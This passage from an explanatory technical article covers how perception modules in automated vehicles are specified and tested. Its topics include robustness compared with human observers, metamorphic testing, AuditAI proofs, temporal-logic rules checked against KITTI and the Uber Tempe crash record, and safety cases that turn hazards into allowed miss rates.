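Both integrals run from v = 0 to v = 1. The score is 1 if the model is at least as accurate as people at every level, and beating people at one level does not make up for a weakness at another. Because the score compares the model with people, a useless classifier scores badly.

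No network matched human accuracy across the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, three of 21 networks kept their answers as consistently as people did, and those three were more accurate than people when the visual change exceeded 0.85. Training on altered images helped; a standard ResNet-50's score for glass blur rose from 0.569 to 0.770 after Shen and colleagues retrained it.

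Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found instead that the best of 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory. They argue that models trained on images from the web have already seen ordinary noise and blur, so they invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. Their result does not contradict the 2024 study, since the distortions, models and viewing times all differed. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the earlier one.

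A module can also be as accurate as people but make different mistakes. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy, then compared errors within each group. Vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. A module that matches average human accuracy could therefore still miss a pedestrian whom nearly every driver would notice.

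Stronger alterations are not always harder for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested 11 vision-language models with 133 kinds and strengths of alteration and reports that an alteration's nominal severity often did not match its difficulty for the models. A module that works under the strongest alteration may therefore fail under a milder one, so testers need to sample the whole tolerated range.

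### Extending the requirements to object detection

A driving system needs boxes as well as classes. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split detection into finding an object and naming it once found. Precision then becomes a product:

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming what was located

People perform the two tasks separately, which gives limits for each. If neither the precision of locating nor that of naming decreases anywhere in the tolerated range, their product cannot decrease, so a detector that meets both smaller requirements also meets the combined one. However, a detector can meet the combined requirement and fail one of the smaller ones. For example, if the precision of locating drops from 0.80 to 0.76 while that of naming rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the product stays at about 0.72.

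Scoring locating and naming separately can reveal differences that a single score hides. Two detectors both had an average precision of 0.39 for people in the Pascal VOC photographs. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well they met the requirements, the first scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for naming, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second may be preferable if the planner brakes for any obstacle, and the first if the planner predicts movement from the class.

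The human experiments for detection covered only frost and brightness, according to *Human Experiment*, a page of the project's online supplement. Neither change moves the objects in an image. The visual change score does not suit shifts, rotations or other geometric changes, and it cannot measure a change in a pedestrian's clothes.

### Where human sight is the wrong standard

The proposal says the module should see what people can see, but the module may also need to see things people cannot. A pedestrian on an unlit road is in the same danger whether or not a human driver could see her. Where people see poorly, the experiment yields a low limit and so a lenient requirement. Human ability is therefore better as a minimum than as a target, and the rest of the requirement has to come from what the vehicle needs to perceive to avoid a collision.

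Viewing time affects even that minimum. Hu and colleagues chose 200 milliseconds to make the comparison between people and networks fairer. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time and 25 metres in 2.5 seconds. A driver can often look at an unclear shape for longer than 200 milliseconds, and people given more time would probably tolerate larger changes. But participants in these experiments know they have to look for a car, while a driver may be looking elsewhere. The designer has to decide which kind of observer the module should match.

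Applying the method to other sensors takes more than changing the limits. VIF relies on the statistics of natural photographs, so it has no obvious meaning for lidar points. Most people have never tried to recognise a cyclist in lidar data, so an experiment would partly measure their lack of practice. For a car with several sensors, testers could show people the camera view of a foggy street and require the combined output of the sensors to be at least as good as their answers. That requirement would still be too weak for radar, which can work in fog too thick for a driver to see through.

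Medical scans need trained observers, and the choice of observers would affect the limits. Even the eight experts in De Fauw and colleagues' retinal study differed in accuracy.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing also checks how outputs change when testers alter the input, but it does not require an experiment with people. It comes from ordinary software testing, where it helps when nobody knows the correct output for a given input. The tester states a relation between two outputs instead:

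C(g(x)) = g′(C(x))

Here g changes the input and g′ makes the matching change to the output. If g adds light noise, g′ changes nothing. If g mirrors an image 1,920 pixels wide, a pedestrian's box that ran from 100 to 200 pixels horizontally should run from 1,720 to 1,820. A program can generate thousands of such tests from unlabelled recordings and report every pair that breaks the relation.

A metamorphic relation has to be right for every output it covers. Mirroring a street turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, so the sign's class should change, while a pedestrian's class should stay the same. The relation also has to cover the right range of transformation strengths. If added frost hides the pedestrian completely, a changed answer isn't a fault. According to Hu and colleagues, metamorphic tests consider all possible strengths instead of looking for the range that leaves human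 judgement unaffected. Prediction-preservation can be seen as a metamorphic relation that has a measured limit on the transformation's strength and allows some changed answers.

A detector that reports nothing satisfies the mirror relation, since an empty list of boxes is still empty when mirrored. Testers can catch it with a relation that requires the output to change. For example, pasting a clearly visible pedestrian into an empty street should add one box. A detector that makes the same mistake before and after every change still passes, so testers also need to set a minimum accuracy on labelled images.

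### AuditAI

AuditAI, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, aims to prove that a model handles changes that are more meaningful than noise. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes "unit tests" such as whether a classifier still recognises eyeglasses when the face turns by up to 30 degrees. A small turn changes many pixels by a large amount, so a limit on pixel changes is a poor way to describe it.

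The method uses a generative model, a network that produces realistic images from a short list of numbers called a latent code. In a good model, changing one number, or a few together, turns the head or adds a smile without changing the rest of the image. An encoder e converts each image x into a code z = e(x), and the classifier computes its answer from the same code. The classifier passes the test if its answer stays correct for every code within ε of z along the chosen direction.

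To prove this, AuditAI passes ranges instead of single numbers through the classifier. Suppose one step computes 2z₁ − z₂, with z₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and z₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The result must lie between 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. The program repeats this for every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for any other class, no code in the range can change the answer. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so a proof can fail even when no counterexample exists. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a tighter version of this calculation and also train the classifier to make the proofs easier.

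The verified error is the share of test images for which the proof fails. For pneumonia in chest X-rays, it was 2 percent with ε = 0.5, 12 percent with ε = 1.0 and 43 percent with ε = 2.0. For eyeglasses under changes of pose, it was 1, 20 and 48 percent. On 100 ImageNet classes, the classifier could tolerate changes of the code of 20 percent of the usual value, compared with 0.21 percent for one trained against pixel changes. But that comparison is at a verified error of 0.88, so the proofs succeeded for only 12 percent of the images. The paper's introduction instead describes this as a verified accuracy of 88 percent.

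Human judgement is used here too, but to set a limit based on how realistic the images are instead of how difficult they are. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw pairs of real and generated X-rays and were asked to pick the real one. With changes up to ε = 1.0 they did little better than guessing, and from ε = 4.0 they were right more than 70 percent of the time, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues leave such large changes out of the specification. However, people without medical training can judge only whether an image looks like an X-ray, not whether the signs of pneumonia in it are right.

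The proof also concerns codes, so the tester has to trust that a direction in the code changes only the feature it is named after. If the direction for "pose" also changes the lighting slightly, a test meant to vary only pose varies lighting too. In the CAMUS specification of Girard-Satabin and colleagues, the designer sets the simulator's parameters directly, while AuditAI has to find such parameters in a trained model.

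Bharadhwaj and colleagues partly tested this by changing the brightness of tower photographs directly in the pixels. By their calculation, such changes could cause failures on 96 of 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified with ε = 0.5. They take this as evidence that the certificates are robust. A 9.6 percent failure rate might be tolerable for a statistical test, but a designer who reads "verified for changes in brightness" would expect no failures.

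## Rules about objects, space and time

Metamorphic tests compare a module's outputs for an image and an altered copy of it. Video already contains similar pairs, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If a module places a car 10 metres ahead in one frame and 25 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, at least one of the positions is wrong. A checker can detect this error without a reference label.

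A designer can write down other conditions of this kind. An object's box doesn't jump across the image between frames. A cyclist doesn't become a pedestrian and then a cyclist again. A 3D box around a car contains at least one lidar point, because the laser should have hit the car. A correct output should meet these conditions, but an output that meets them can still be wrong. Once somebody has written the conditions in a formal language, a program can check them on any amount of unlabelled video.

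### From signals to boxes

Such languages mostly build on temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually" and similar operators to ordinary logic. Engineers use signal temporal logic (STL) to check control systems. For example, the formula □(distance > 2) means that a distance always stays above 2 metres. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) explain that STL does not suit perception outputs because it needs a fixed set of signals, but the number of objects changes from frame to frame. STL also cannot compare an object in one frame with an object in another.

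Three later logics removed these limits step by step. Con-spec formulas describe a single image, while these describe a whole recording.

| Logic | What it added | A rule it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL, 2018) | Objects, with identity, class and confidence | An object keeps its class |
| Spatio-temporal quality logic (STQL) | Boxes as regions, with overlap and area | An object's box overlaps its previous box by at least 30 percent |
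| Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) | Time operators that combine regions from several frames | Some point stays inside an object's box for the next three frames |

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduced STPL and translated more than a dozen example requirements into it. STPL also handles 3D boxes, which TQTL cannot relate to each other.

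### Translating a rule

Take the rule that an object keeps its class once it has one. In STPL it reads:

□ ∀Id₁@x. ( C(Id₁) > 0 ⇒ □ ∀Id₂. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₂ = Id₁) ⇒ C(Id₂) = C(Id₁) ) )

| Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | In every frame of the recording, |
| ∀Id₁@x. | for every object Id₁ in that frame (store the frame as x), |
| C(Id₁) > 0 ⇒ | if the object has a class (0 means "no class yet"), |
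| □ ∀Id₂. | then in every frame from x onwards, for every object Id₂, |
| F − x ≥ 1 ∧ Id₂ = Id₁ ⇒ | if the frame is later than x and Id₂ is the same object, |
| C(Id₂) = C(Id₁) | its class is the one it had in frame x. |

Ordinary temporal logic lacks @x, which makes C(Id₁) refer to the class in the stored frame. Without it, C(Id₁) would refer to the current frame, so the formula would compare the object's class with itself and could never fail.

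Most rules need only a few more symbols. ◇ means "in this frame or some later one", ○ means "in the next frame", and ∃Id means "for at least one object". τ − x is the time in seconds since frame x, P(Id) is the confidence of an object, σ(Id) is its box, and ⊓ gives the region two boxes share.

### Six frames of a cyclist

The formula above is half of the STPL version of the paper's first requirement. In words, the requirement is that a new object gets a class within one second, "after which the object does not change class until it disappears". Hekmatnejad and colleagues test it on six frames from KITTI, with boxes and classes from a detector called SqueezeDet and identities that they assigned by hand. Object 2 is the cyclist:

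| Time (s) | Class | Confidence | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 0.04 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 0.08 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 0.12 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 0.16 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 0.20 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues call the change in the third frame a violation. But the excerpt lasts only 0.2 seconds, and the sentence allows one second for assigning a class. Whether the cyclist example violates the rule depends on what "after which" refers to.

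If it refers to the moment the object gets its first class, the cyclist has a class at 0.00 seconds and loses it at 0.08, which violates the rule. If it refers to the end of the one-second period, the module may change the object's class until then. No object in the excerpt is a second old, so none can violate the rule yet. A designer who wants this reading could replace the condition C(Id₁) > 0 with Age(Id₁) ≥ 1, where Age is the time since the first detection. STPL has no such function, though its software lets users add their own.

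The ambiguity in the sentence is easy to miss, but writing the formula requires choosing one reading. The published formula uses the stricter reading and applies the one-second limit only to objects that the module first detects without a class.

Neither reading is obviously right for a car. The strict one forbids corrections, so a module breaks the rule if it first mistakes a distant pedestrian for a car and then classifies her correctly. The lenient one permits a second of flickering, during which a car at 10 metres per second covers 10 metres. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also suggest requiring the right class in, say, four of every five frames. Object 2 would fail even that rule, because it is classified as a cyclist in only three of the first five frames and three of the last five.

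Writing a formula can also introduce a new mistake. The published formula for objects that start without a class requires each one to be present, with a class, in every frame after some point. A car that gets its class in time and then drives out of view violates this formula, although the sentence explicitly ends the obligation when the object disappears.

The rule also depends on the tracker assigning identities correctly. In the third frame, object 2 has nearly the same box as before (an IoU of 0.76 with the previous one), so the detector really did change the class. In the fifth frame, the box is half as wide. Its IoU with the cyclist's previous box is only 0.43, but its IoU with a second box, which the detector had drawn around the rider alone and labelled "pedestrian", is 0.82. This "class change" is therefore probably a tracking error in which the identity moved from one box to the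 other. Someone who sees only the violation cannot tell whether the classifier or the tracker caused it.

### Hidden cars and empty boxes

The lidar rule needs a function that STPL's basic grammar does not include. Hekmatnejad and colleagues add E(Id), which is true if an object's 3D box contains no lidar points. The rule for cars is then

□ ∀Id. ( C(Id) = Car ⇒ ¬E(Id) )

Correct perception does not always satisfy this rule. In a nuScenes recording, one car hides another for two frames. The hidden car keeps its box, which is empty because no laser pulse reaches the car. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that a tracker can be right to keep the box, since the car still exists. Their full requirement therefore allows empty boxes for hidden cars and needs another new function that computes whether two cars are visible from a third.

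The opposite case occurs in another nuScenes recording, where a car has no lidar points and no box in one frame, and has both in the next. The lidar rule cannot catch this because there is no box to inspect. A rule that an approaching car must also exist in the previous frame catches it, but one frame late.

Under a related rule, if a module confidently detects an object away from the image border and the object is missing from the next frame, another object must have hidden it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this rule to KITTI's human labels as if a perception module had produced them. They report inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the program found three frames with this inconsistency in less than two seconds.

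The figure of 17 out of 21 counts recordings with at least one inconsistency, so it isn't directly comparable to the label error rates of a few percent found in other datasets. An inconsistency is also not always an error. Under the rule, an object counts as hidden when its box overlaps another object's box, but walls and hedges have no boxes in KITTI. A car that disappears behind a hedge could therefore break the rule even if its label is right. Someone still has to look at the flagged frames, but there are far fewer of them than in the full dataset.

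### The cost of checking

Rules that compare several objects are expensive because the program has to try every combination. The vanishing rule uses three object variables. With 5 objects in a frame there are 5³ = 125 combinations, and with 40 there are 64,000. Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured the effect on 25 frames:

| Objects per frame (maximum) | Time to check (s) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
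| 20 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 20.0 |

Checking time also grows faster than the length of the recording. Checking a rule that every box stays exactly where it is took 16 seconds for 100 frames and 64 seconds for 200. Checking a rule with one object variable and no comparison between frames took 0.008 seconds for 200 frames.

Checking arbitrary STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for all of them. Most of the difficulty comes from formulas that store several frames and use them together, for example to require that an object's confidence lie between those of two objects from two earlier frames. If a formula never uses a stored frame or object inside the part governed by another stored frame, checking time grows only polynomially with the length of the recording. The class rule meets this restriction. The exponent still depends on the number of object variables, so designers have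 reason to keep rules short.

### Checking while the car drives

Balakrishnan and colleagues' tool, PerceMon, checks STQL rules frame by frame while the perception module runs. It keeps a limited number of past frames in memory and can wait for a limited number of future ones. It can therefore check a rule about past frames immediately, but checks a rule about the next second with a one-second delay.

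Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the tool in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the YOLO detector and a separate tracker. In one scene a cyclist crossed a badly lit road, and in another a half-hidden pedestrian stepped out suddenly. With ten objects per frame, each of two rules took about 0.6 milliseconds or less to check, which is negligible at ten frames a second. But going from five objects to ten made the two checks about 27 and 39 times slower, so these timings may not hold for a crowded crossing. The paper reports how long the checks took but not how many perception errors they found.

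One rule requires any object with confidence above 0.8, away from the image margins, to have existed in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. It would catch the kind of error in the Apollo run described earlier, in which the software lost a pedestrian for a few frames. But because the rule checks only the objects in the current frame, it reports the gap only when the pedestrian reappears, and by then the Apollo car could no longer stop. A rule that checks whether each object in the previous frame is still present would report the loss immediately. The published rule also flags a correct output when a child runs out from behind a van and the detector is confident as soon as she appears.

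The other rule requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 percent. Its formula, as printed, has this structure:

∀id₁. previous frame: ∃id₂. ( id₁ = id₂ ⇒ overlap ≥ 0.3 )

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The formula therefore holds whenever the previous frame contains any other object, because the program can choose that object as id₂. In the KITTI excerpt, object 3 moves from 522–632 pixels in the first frame to 877–972 in the second because its identity moved to another pedestrian. The rule should catch this kind of jump, but the program can choose object 1, a car, as id₂. Since 3 ≠ 1, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true and object 3 passes.

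Replacing ∃ with ∀ repairs the formula without flagging new objects. Replacing ⇒ with ∧ also catches the jump, but it flags every new object, since a new object has no earlier box. A designer can find such mistakes by testing each formula on a few outputs that should fail, before trusting the thousands of outputs that pass.

### Relations between objects and between modules

Rules about roads are awkward to write in coordinates. Hekmatnejad and colleagues need four inequalities to say that a car is on the drivable surface ahead, and they note that lanes would make the rule simpler and more realistic. A scene graph has lanes, road users and signs as its nodes, and named relations such as "in", "behind" or "next to" as its edges. With these, a designer can require every moving car to be in some lane, or forbid two cars from each being behind the other in the same lane.

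Rules about relations can expose errors that are stable over time. A pedestrian detected "on top of" a bus for ten seconds is probably part of an advertisement. However, other software has to compute the relations, usually from the same boxes and a map. If a lane boundary is in the wrong place, a correctly detected car can appear to be in no lane.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) also uses a graph, but to find which part of the perception system is at fault. The diagnostic graph contains the system's modules, their outputs and the tests that compare those outputs. The method doesn't require knowing how a module works internally.

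Suppose a camera module and a lidar module each report a list of obstacles, and a fusion module combines them into a third list. Three tests compare the lists in pairs. The camera list disagrees with the other two, which agree with each other. A fault in the camera list alone would explain all three results, but so would the lidar and fused lists both being wrong in the same way. One of the methods that Antonante and colleagues propose chooses the smallest set of faults that explains the results, which here is the single fault in the camera list. Others estimate probabilities or train a neural network to predict the faults.

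The smallest explanation is not always the right one. The fusion module takes the lidar list as input, so it can repeat a false obstacle from the lidar, and agreement between the two is weak evidence. The amount of redundancy also limits which faults the tests can locate. With only a camera and a lidar, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong but not which. Antonante and colleagues derive how many simultaneous faults a given set of tests can always identify. They tested their monitors on Apollo in a simulator. The monitors typically took less than five milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

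### The perception record of the Tempe crash

We can try these rules on the record of the Uber crash. The NTSB published the class and predicted path that the software assigned to the woman at each change. In the table, "static" means the software predicted she would stay where she was.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
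| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The class changes did more harm than wrong labels alone because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever it changed the object's class. At each change, it treated a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds as an object with no known movement. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause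 and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

The designer's handling of the class "other" determines when a class-stability rule would have raised an alarm. The lidar detection at 5.2 seconds is a sensible starting point, because the software treated it as a new object.

| Rule | First alarm (seconds before impact) |
|---|---|
| No change of class, counting "other" as a class | 4.2 |
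| No change once the object has a named class (the STPL formula) | about 3.8 |
| No change from one named class to another | 2.6 |

The one-second grace period makes no difference to the STPL rule here, because it ends at 4.2 seconds, just as "vehicle" first appears, and the flickering starts 0.4 seconds later.

A designer could also write a rule that if an object has moved more than a metre in the past second, its predicted path must not be static. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have triggered this alarm at about 4.2 seconds. This rule is the most informative of the set because its alarm directly indicates the lost history. The lidar rule and the jump rule would probably not have raised an alarm, since the lidar kept detecting a real object that moved at walking pace.

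Any of these alarms would have left room to stop. The car was moving at about 20 metres per second, and stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. At 2.6 seconds before, about 48 metres remained, which is enough only if braking starts within about 0.3 seconds.

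But an alarm about a changed class does not show that the car should brake. The same STPL rule fires within 0.08 seconds on the KITTI cyclist, and braking hard for every such flicker would also be dangerous. The alarms would have been more useful months earlier, when an engineer could have run the rules on recorded drives, found objects that lost their history with every change of class, and repaired the software.

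A monitor would also need its own way of following objects, in case the tracker assigns a new identity when the class changes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects by overlapping boxes of the same class instead of by equal identities. For a class-stability rule, the designer would have to drop the same-class requirement, or the rule would miss the class changes it should find.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the new version contained other changes, the result does not show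 how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

### Errors that stay the same

Suppose the software had instead classified the woman as a vehicle from the first detection until the impact. Her class would never have changed, and her box would have moved smoothly and contained lidar points. The output would have passed every class-stability rule in the table, although the class was wrong in every frame. The software might still have predicted that she would continue along the left lane.

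Comparing sensors helps only if they make different mistakes. In the Tempe crash, radar classified the object as a vehicle and lidar classified it as unknown, so a test that compared them could have raised an alarm 5.2 seconds before impact. The explanation with the fewest faults would have been that one sensor's classification was wrong, but both were wrong because the object was a pedestrian.

Missing objects are even harder to catch because most of these formulas begin with "for every object". A module that never reports a pedestrian in dark clothes therefore doesn't violate them by missing her. A rule can expose the error only if the module detects her at least once or another sensor does. Otherwise the checker needs information from outside the perception system, such as a reference label.

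## Deriving perception requirements from hazards

A detector that loses a pedestrian for a single frame breaks any rule against vanishing objects, but the car may still have plenty of time to stop. The number of frames the detector can safely miss depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance to the pedestrian. Engineers therefore work out the limit from the harm they want to prevent.

### From "do not hit pedestrians" to nine frames

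Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

v² / (2a) = 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres

Suppose also that the detector must find pedestrians from 40 metres away, and that the system takes 0.5 seconds to react to a detection. The car travels another 7.5 metres in that time, so the detector must find the pedestrian before the car is 26.25 metres from her. The car takes about 0.9 seconds to drive from 40 metres to 26.25 metres away, so at ten frames a second the detector has nine frames in which to find her.

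"Do not hit pedestrians" now becomes a requirement that the detector find every pedestrian in the car's path at least once between 40 and 26.25 metres. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a fraction p of frames, and the misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in all nine frames in that range with probability p⁹. With a miss rate of 30 percent, that is 0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002, or about one encounter in 50,000.

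Engineers can also derive the allowed miss rate from an acceptable failure rate. If they accept one failure in a million encounters, p⁹ may be at most 0.000001, so the detector may miss a pedestrian in up to 21 percent of frames.

The result depends heavily on assumptions about other parts of the car. On a wet road where the car can brake only at 4 m/s², it needs 28.1 metres to stop. That leaves time for two frames, and the probability of missing both is 0.09. If the tracker reports a pedestrian only after three detections, the chance of getting fewer than three in nine frames is about 0.004, over 200 times the original figure. Perception contracts extend this kind of reasoning from missed frames to sets of allowed outputs.

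### Why real misses come in runs

The least realistic assumption is that the misses are independent. Neighbouring frames are so alike that whatever made the detector miss a pedestrian in one frame, such as dark clothes, will probably make it miss her in the next.

Suppose the detector misses 80 percent of pedestrians in only 15 percent of frames, but the other 20 percent are hard to see and it misses them in 90 percent of frames. The average miss rate is still 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.30. The probability of nine misses in a row is now

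0.8 × 0.15⁹ + 0.2 × 0.90⁹ ≈ 0.08

The detector fails in one encounter in 13 instead of one in 50,000, and nearly all the failures involve the hard pedestrians. If it always found 70 percent of pedestrians and never found the rest, the probability of failure would be 0.30.

A faster camera helps less than it would if misses were independent. At 20 frames a second the detector gets 18 chances, which would cut the probability of failure to 0.0000000004 if misses were independent, but cuts it only to 0.03 with the mixture of easy and hard pedestrians.

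It is therefore safer to state the requirement per encounter and to test whether the detector found each pedestrian in time. This requires a much larger test, because by the 3/n bound, supporting a claim of one failure in 50,000 approaches takes 150,000 approaches without a failure.

### A safety case for a lidar detector

A complete argument has to cover many hazards besides a pedestrian in one lane. Engineers usually present it as a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that engineers derive each learned component's safety requirements by analysing how the component could contribute to the system's hazards.

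Salay and colleagues found that earlier safety cases skipped this step or described it only vaguely. One template they reviewed contains a claim about the whole vehicle (at most 89 crashes per million miles) and a claim about a detector (it identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them), but nothing that connects the two figures.

Their own template, ISCaP, supplies the connection as a chain of probabilities. The top claim is that misperceptions cause a crash in at most a share γ of all moments of driving. The designer divides γ among the known hazards, like a budget, and keeps some back for hazards that nobody has listed. The share for each hazard is a product of three limits:

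- Exposure is how often the dangerous situation occurs. The evidence comes from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle.
- The misperception rate is how often the module, in that situation, makes a series of errors that could lead to a crash. The evidence comes from tests of the module, divided by conditions such as rain or crowding.
- The crash rate is how often such a series of errors does end in a crash. Simulation can provide an estimate.

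Another claim is that no other series of errors could cause a crash in that situation. For the unlisted hazards, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

They worked through one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a lidar detector called PointPillars. The automated car drives at up to 11.11 metres per second and receives ten frames a second. Its tracker keeps a detected car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Simulation and a physical model showed that, in the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds causes a crash. An interruption that long takes five more missed frames, so the hazard requires at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames.

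The team measured how often PointPillars missed the car ahead in KITTI frames, took an upper 99 percent confidence limit, and calculated the probability of 14 or more misses:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on the probability of 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

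Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the limit is about 0.0001 per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres and, to be cautious, that every such series of misses ends in a crash. The final limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second of driving, which allows one crash every 5,000 kilometres.

That figure is an upper limit, not a prediction. Crowded scenes contribute 89 percent of it, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because the sample of crowded frames is small. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the crowded limit would fall from 0.002 to about 0.000003. The published limit is still too low for the data, because it uses a normal approximation that works badly with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 15 percent instead of 11, and the probability of 14 or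 more misses at about 0.04.

The count of 14 is also incomplete because it assumes that the tracker has already found the stopped car. If the detector misses the car from the start, there is no track to keep. Comfortable braking should begin 34.7 metres away, and even emergency braking is too late below 21.6 metres. At a steady 11.11 metres per second, the automated car travels from the first distance to the second in 1.2 seconds, so 12 misses are enough to make emergency braking too late.

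The weakest step is the one from single frames to a series of misses, because it again assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every later frame too. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is of a type that PointPillars never recognises. Those cars alone produce a misperception rate of 0.001 per approach, ten times the limit calculated for all cars together. Testing more frames of ordinary cars would lower the calculated limit but leave this risk unchanged. Salay and colleagues want a separate formula for unusual cars, but a designer would first have to know which cars are unusual for the detector.

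### Searching for situations that break the requirement

One way to find the hard cases is to search for them in a simulator. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a method called REAL that starts from a standard formula of requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

A system that meets the specification S satisfies the requirement R when the assumptions D about the environment hold. A failure is a situation in which D holds but the system violates R. Engineers can respond by changing the system, making the requirement more precise, or narrowing the assumptions.

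The team tested REAL on a simulated car with a YOLOv5 pedestrian detector and a simple braking controller. An evolutionary program generated scenarios and favoured those that ended in a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking. With weather and clothing contrast held fixed, the detector consistently failed to recognise children confidently enough to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was fairly stable. In 50 percent fog it missed children every time and sometimes detected adults late. The team then tried several repairs:

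| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger version of the detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but failures at short distance continued |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
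| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's failures to its slower computation, but something else probably delayed the braking. The detector takes 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, and a car at 15 metres per second travels only 2.4 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

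The successful repairs also need confirmation. The 1,000 examples came from a dataset made with the same simulator as the tests, so the detector may have learned what simulated children look like. The original fog experiment had five runs per type of pedestrian. If the repeat also had five, a detector that fails 45 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The 8 percent in the last row is two collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 23 percent. A car that brakes at 30 percent confidence will presumably also brake for more things that are not pedestrians. The team saw this trade-off in an earlier repair, when they changed the detector and its thresholds.

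Changing the assumptions takes the least work of any repair and is the easiest to abuse, because a designer could reclassify any failure as a success by declaring the situation out of scope. Bennaceur and colleagues count 50 percent fog as a plausible driving condition, and therefore as a real failure, but exclude extreme fog. Hodge and colleagues make a similar distinction for traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions, but a rare European sign is inside them even if the training data contain very few examples of it. They add that a system has to detect when it has left its operating conditions, because its safety guarantees no longer hold. A limit on fog therefore adds a perception requirement to measure visibility.

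### When somebody causes the misses on purpose

Frequencies from past driving are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can choose the time and place. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes analysing accidents and attacks together. Its workflow combines two methods that the car industry already uses. The hazard analysis of ISO 26262 rates how severe the harm from a malfunction could be, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver could regain control. The threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard, rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is.

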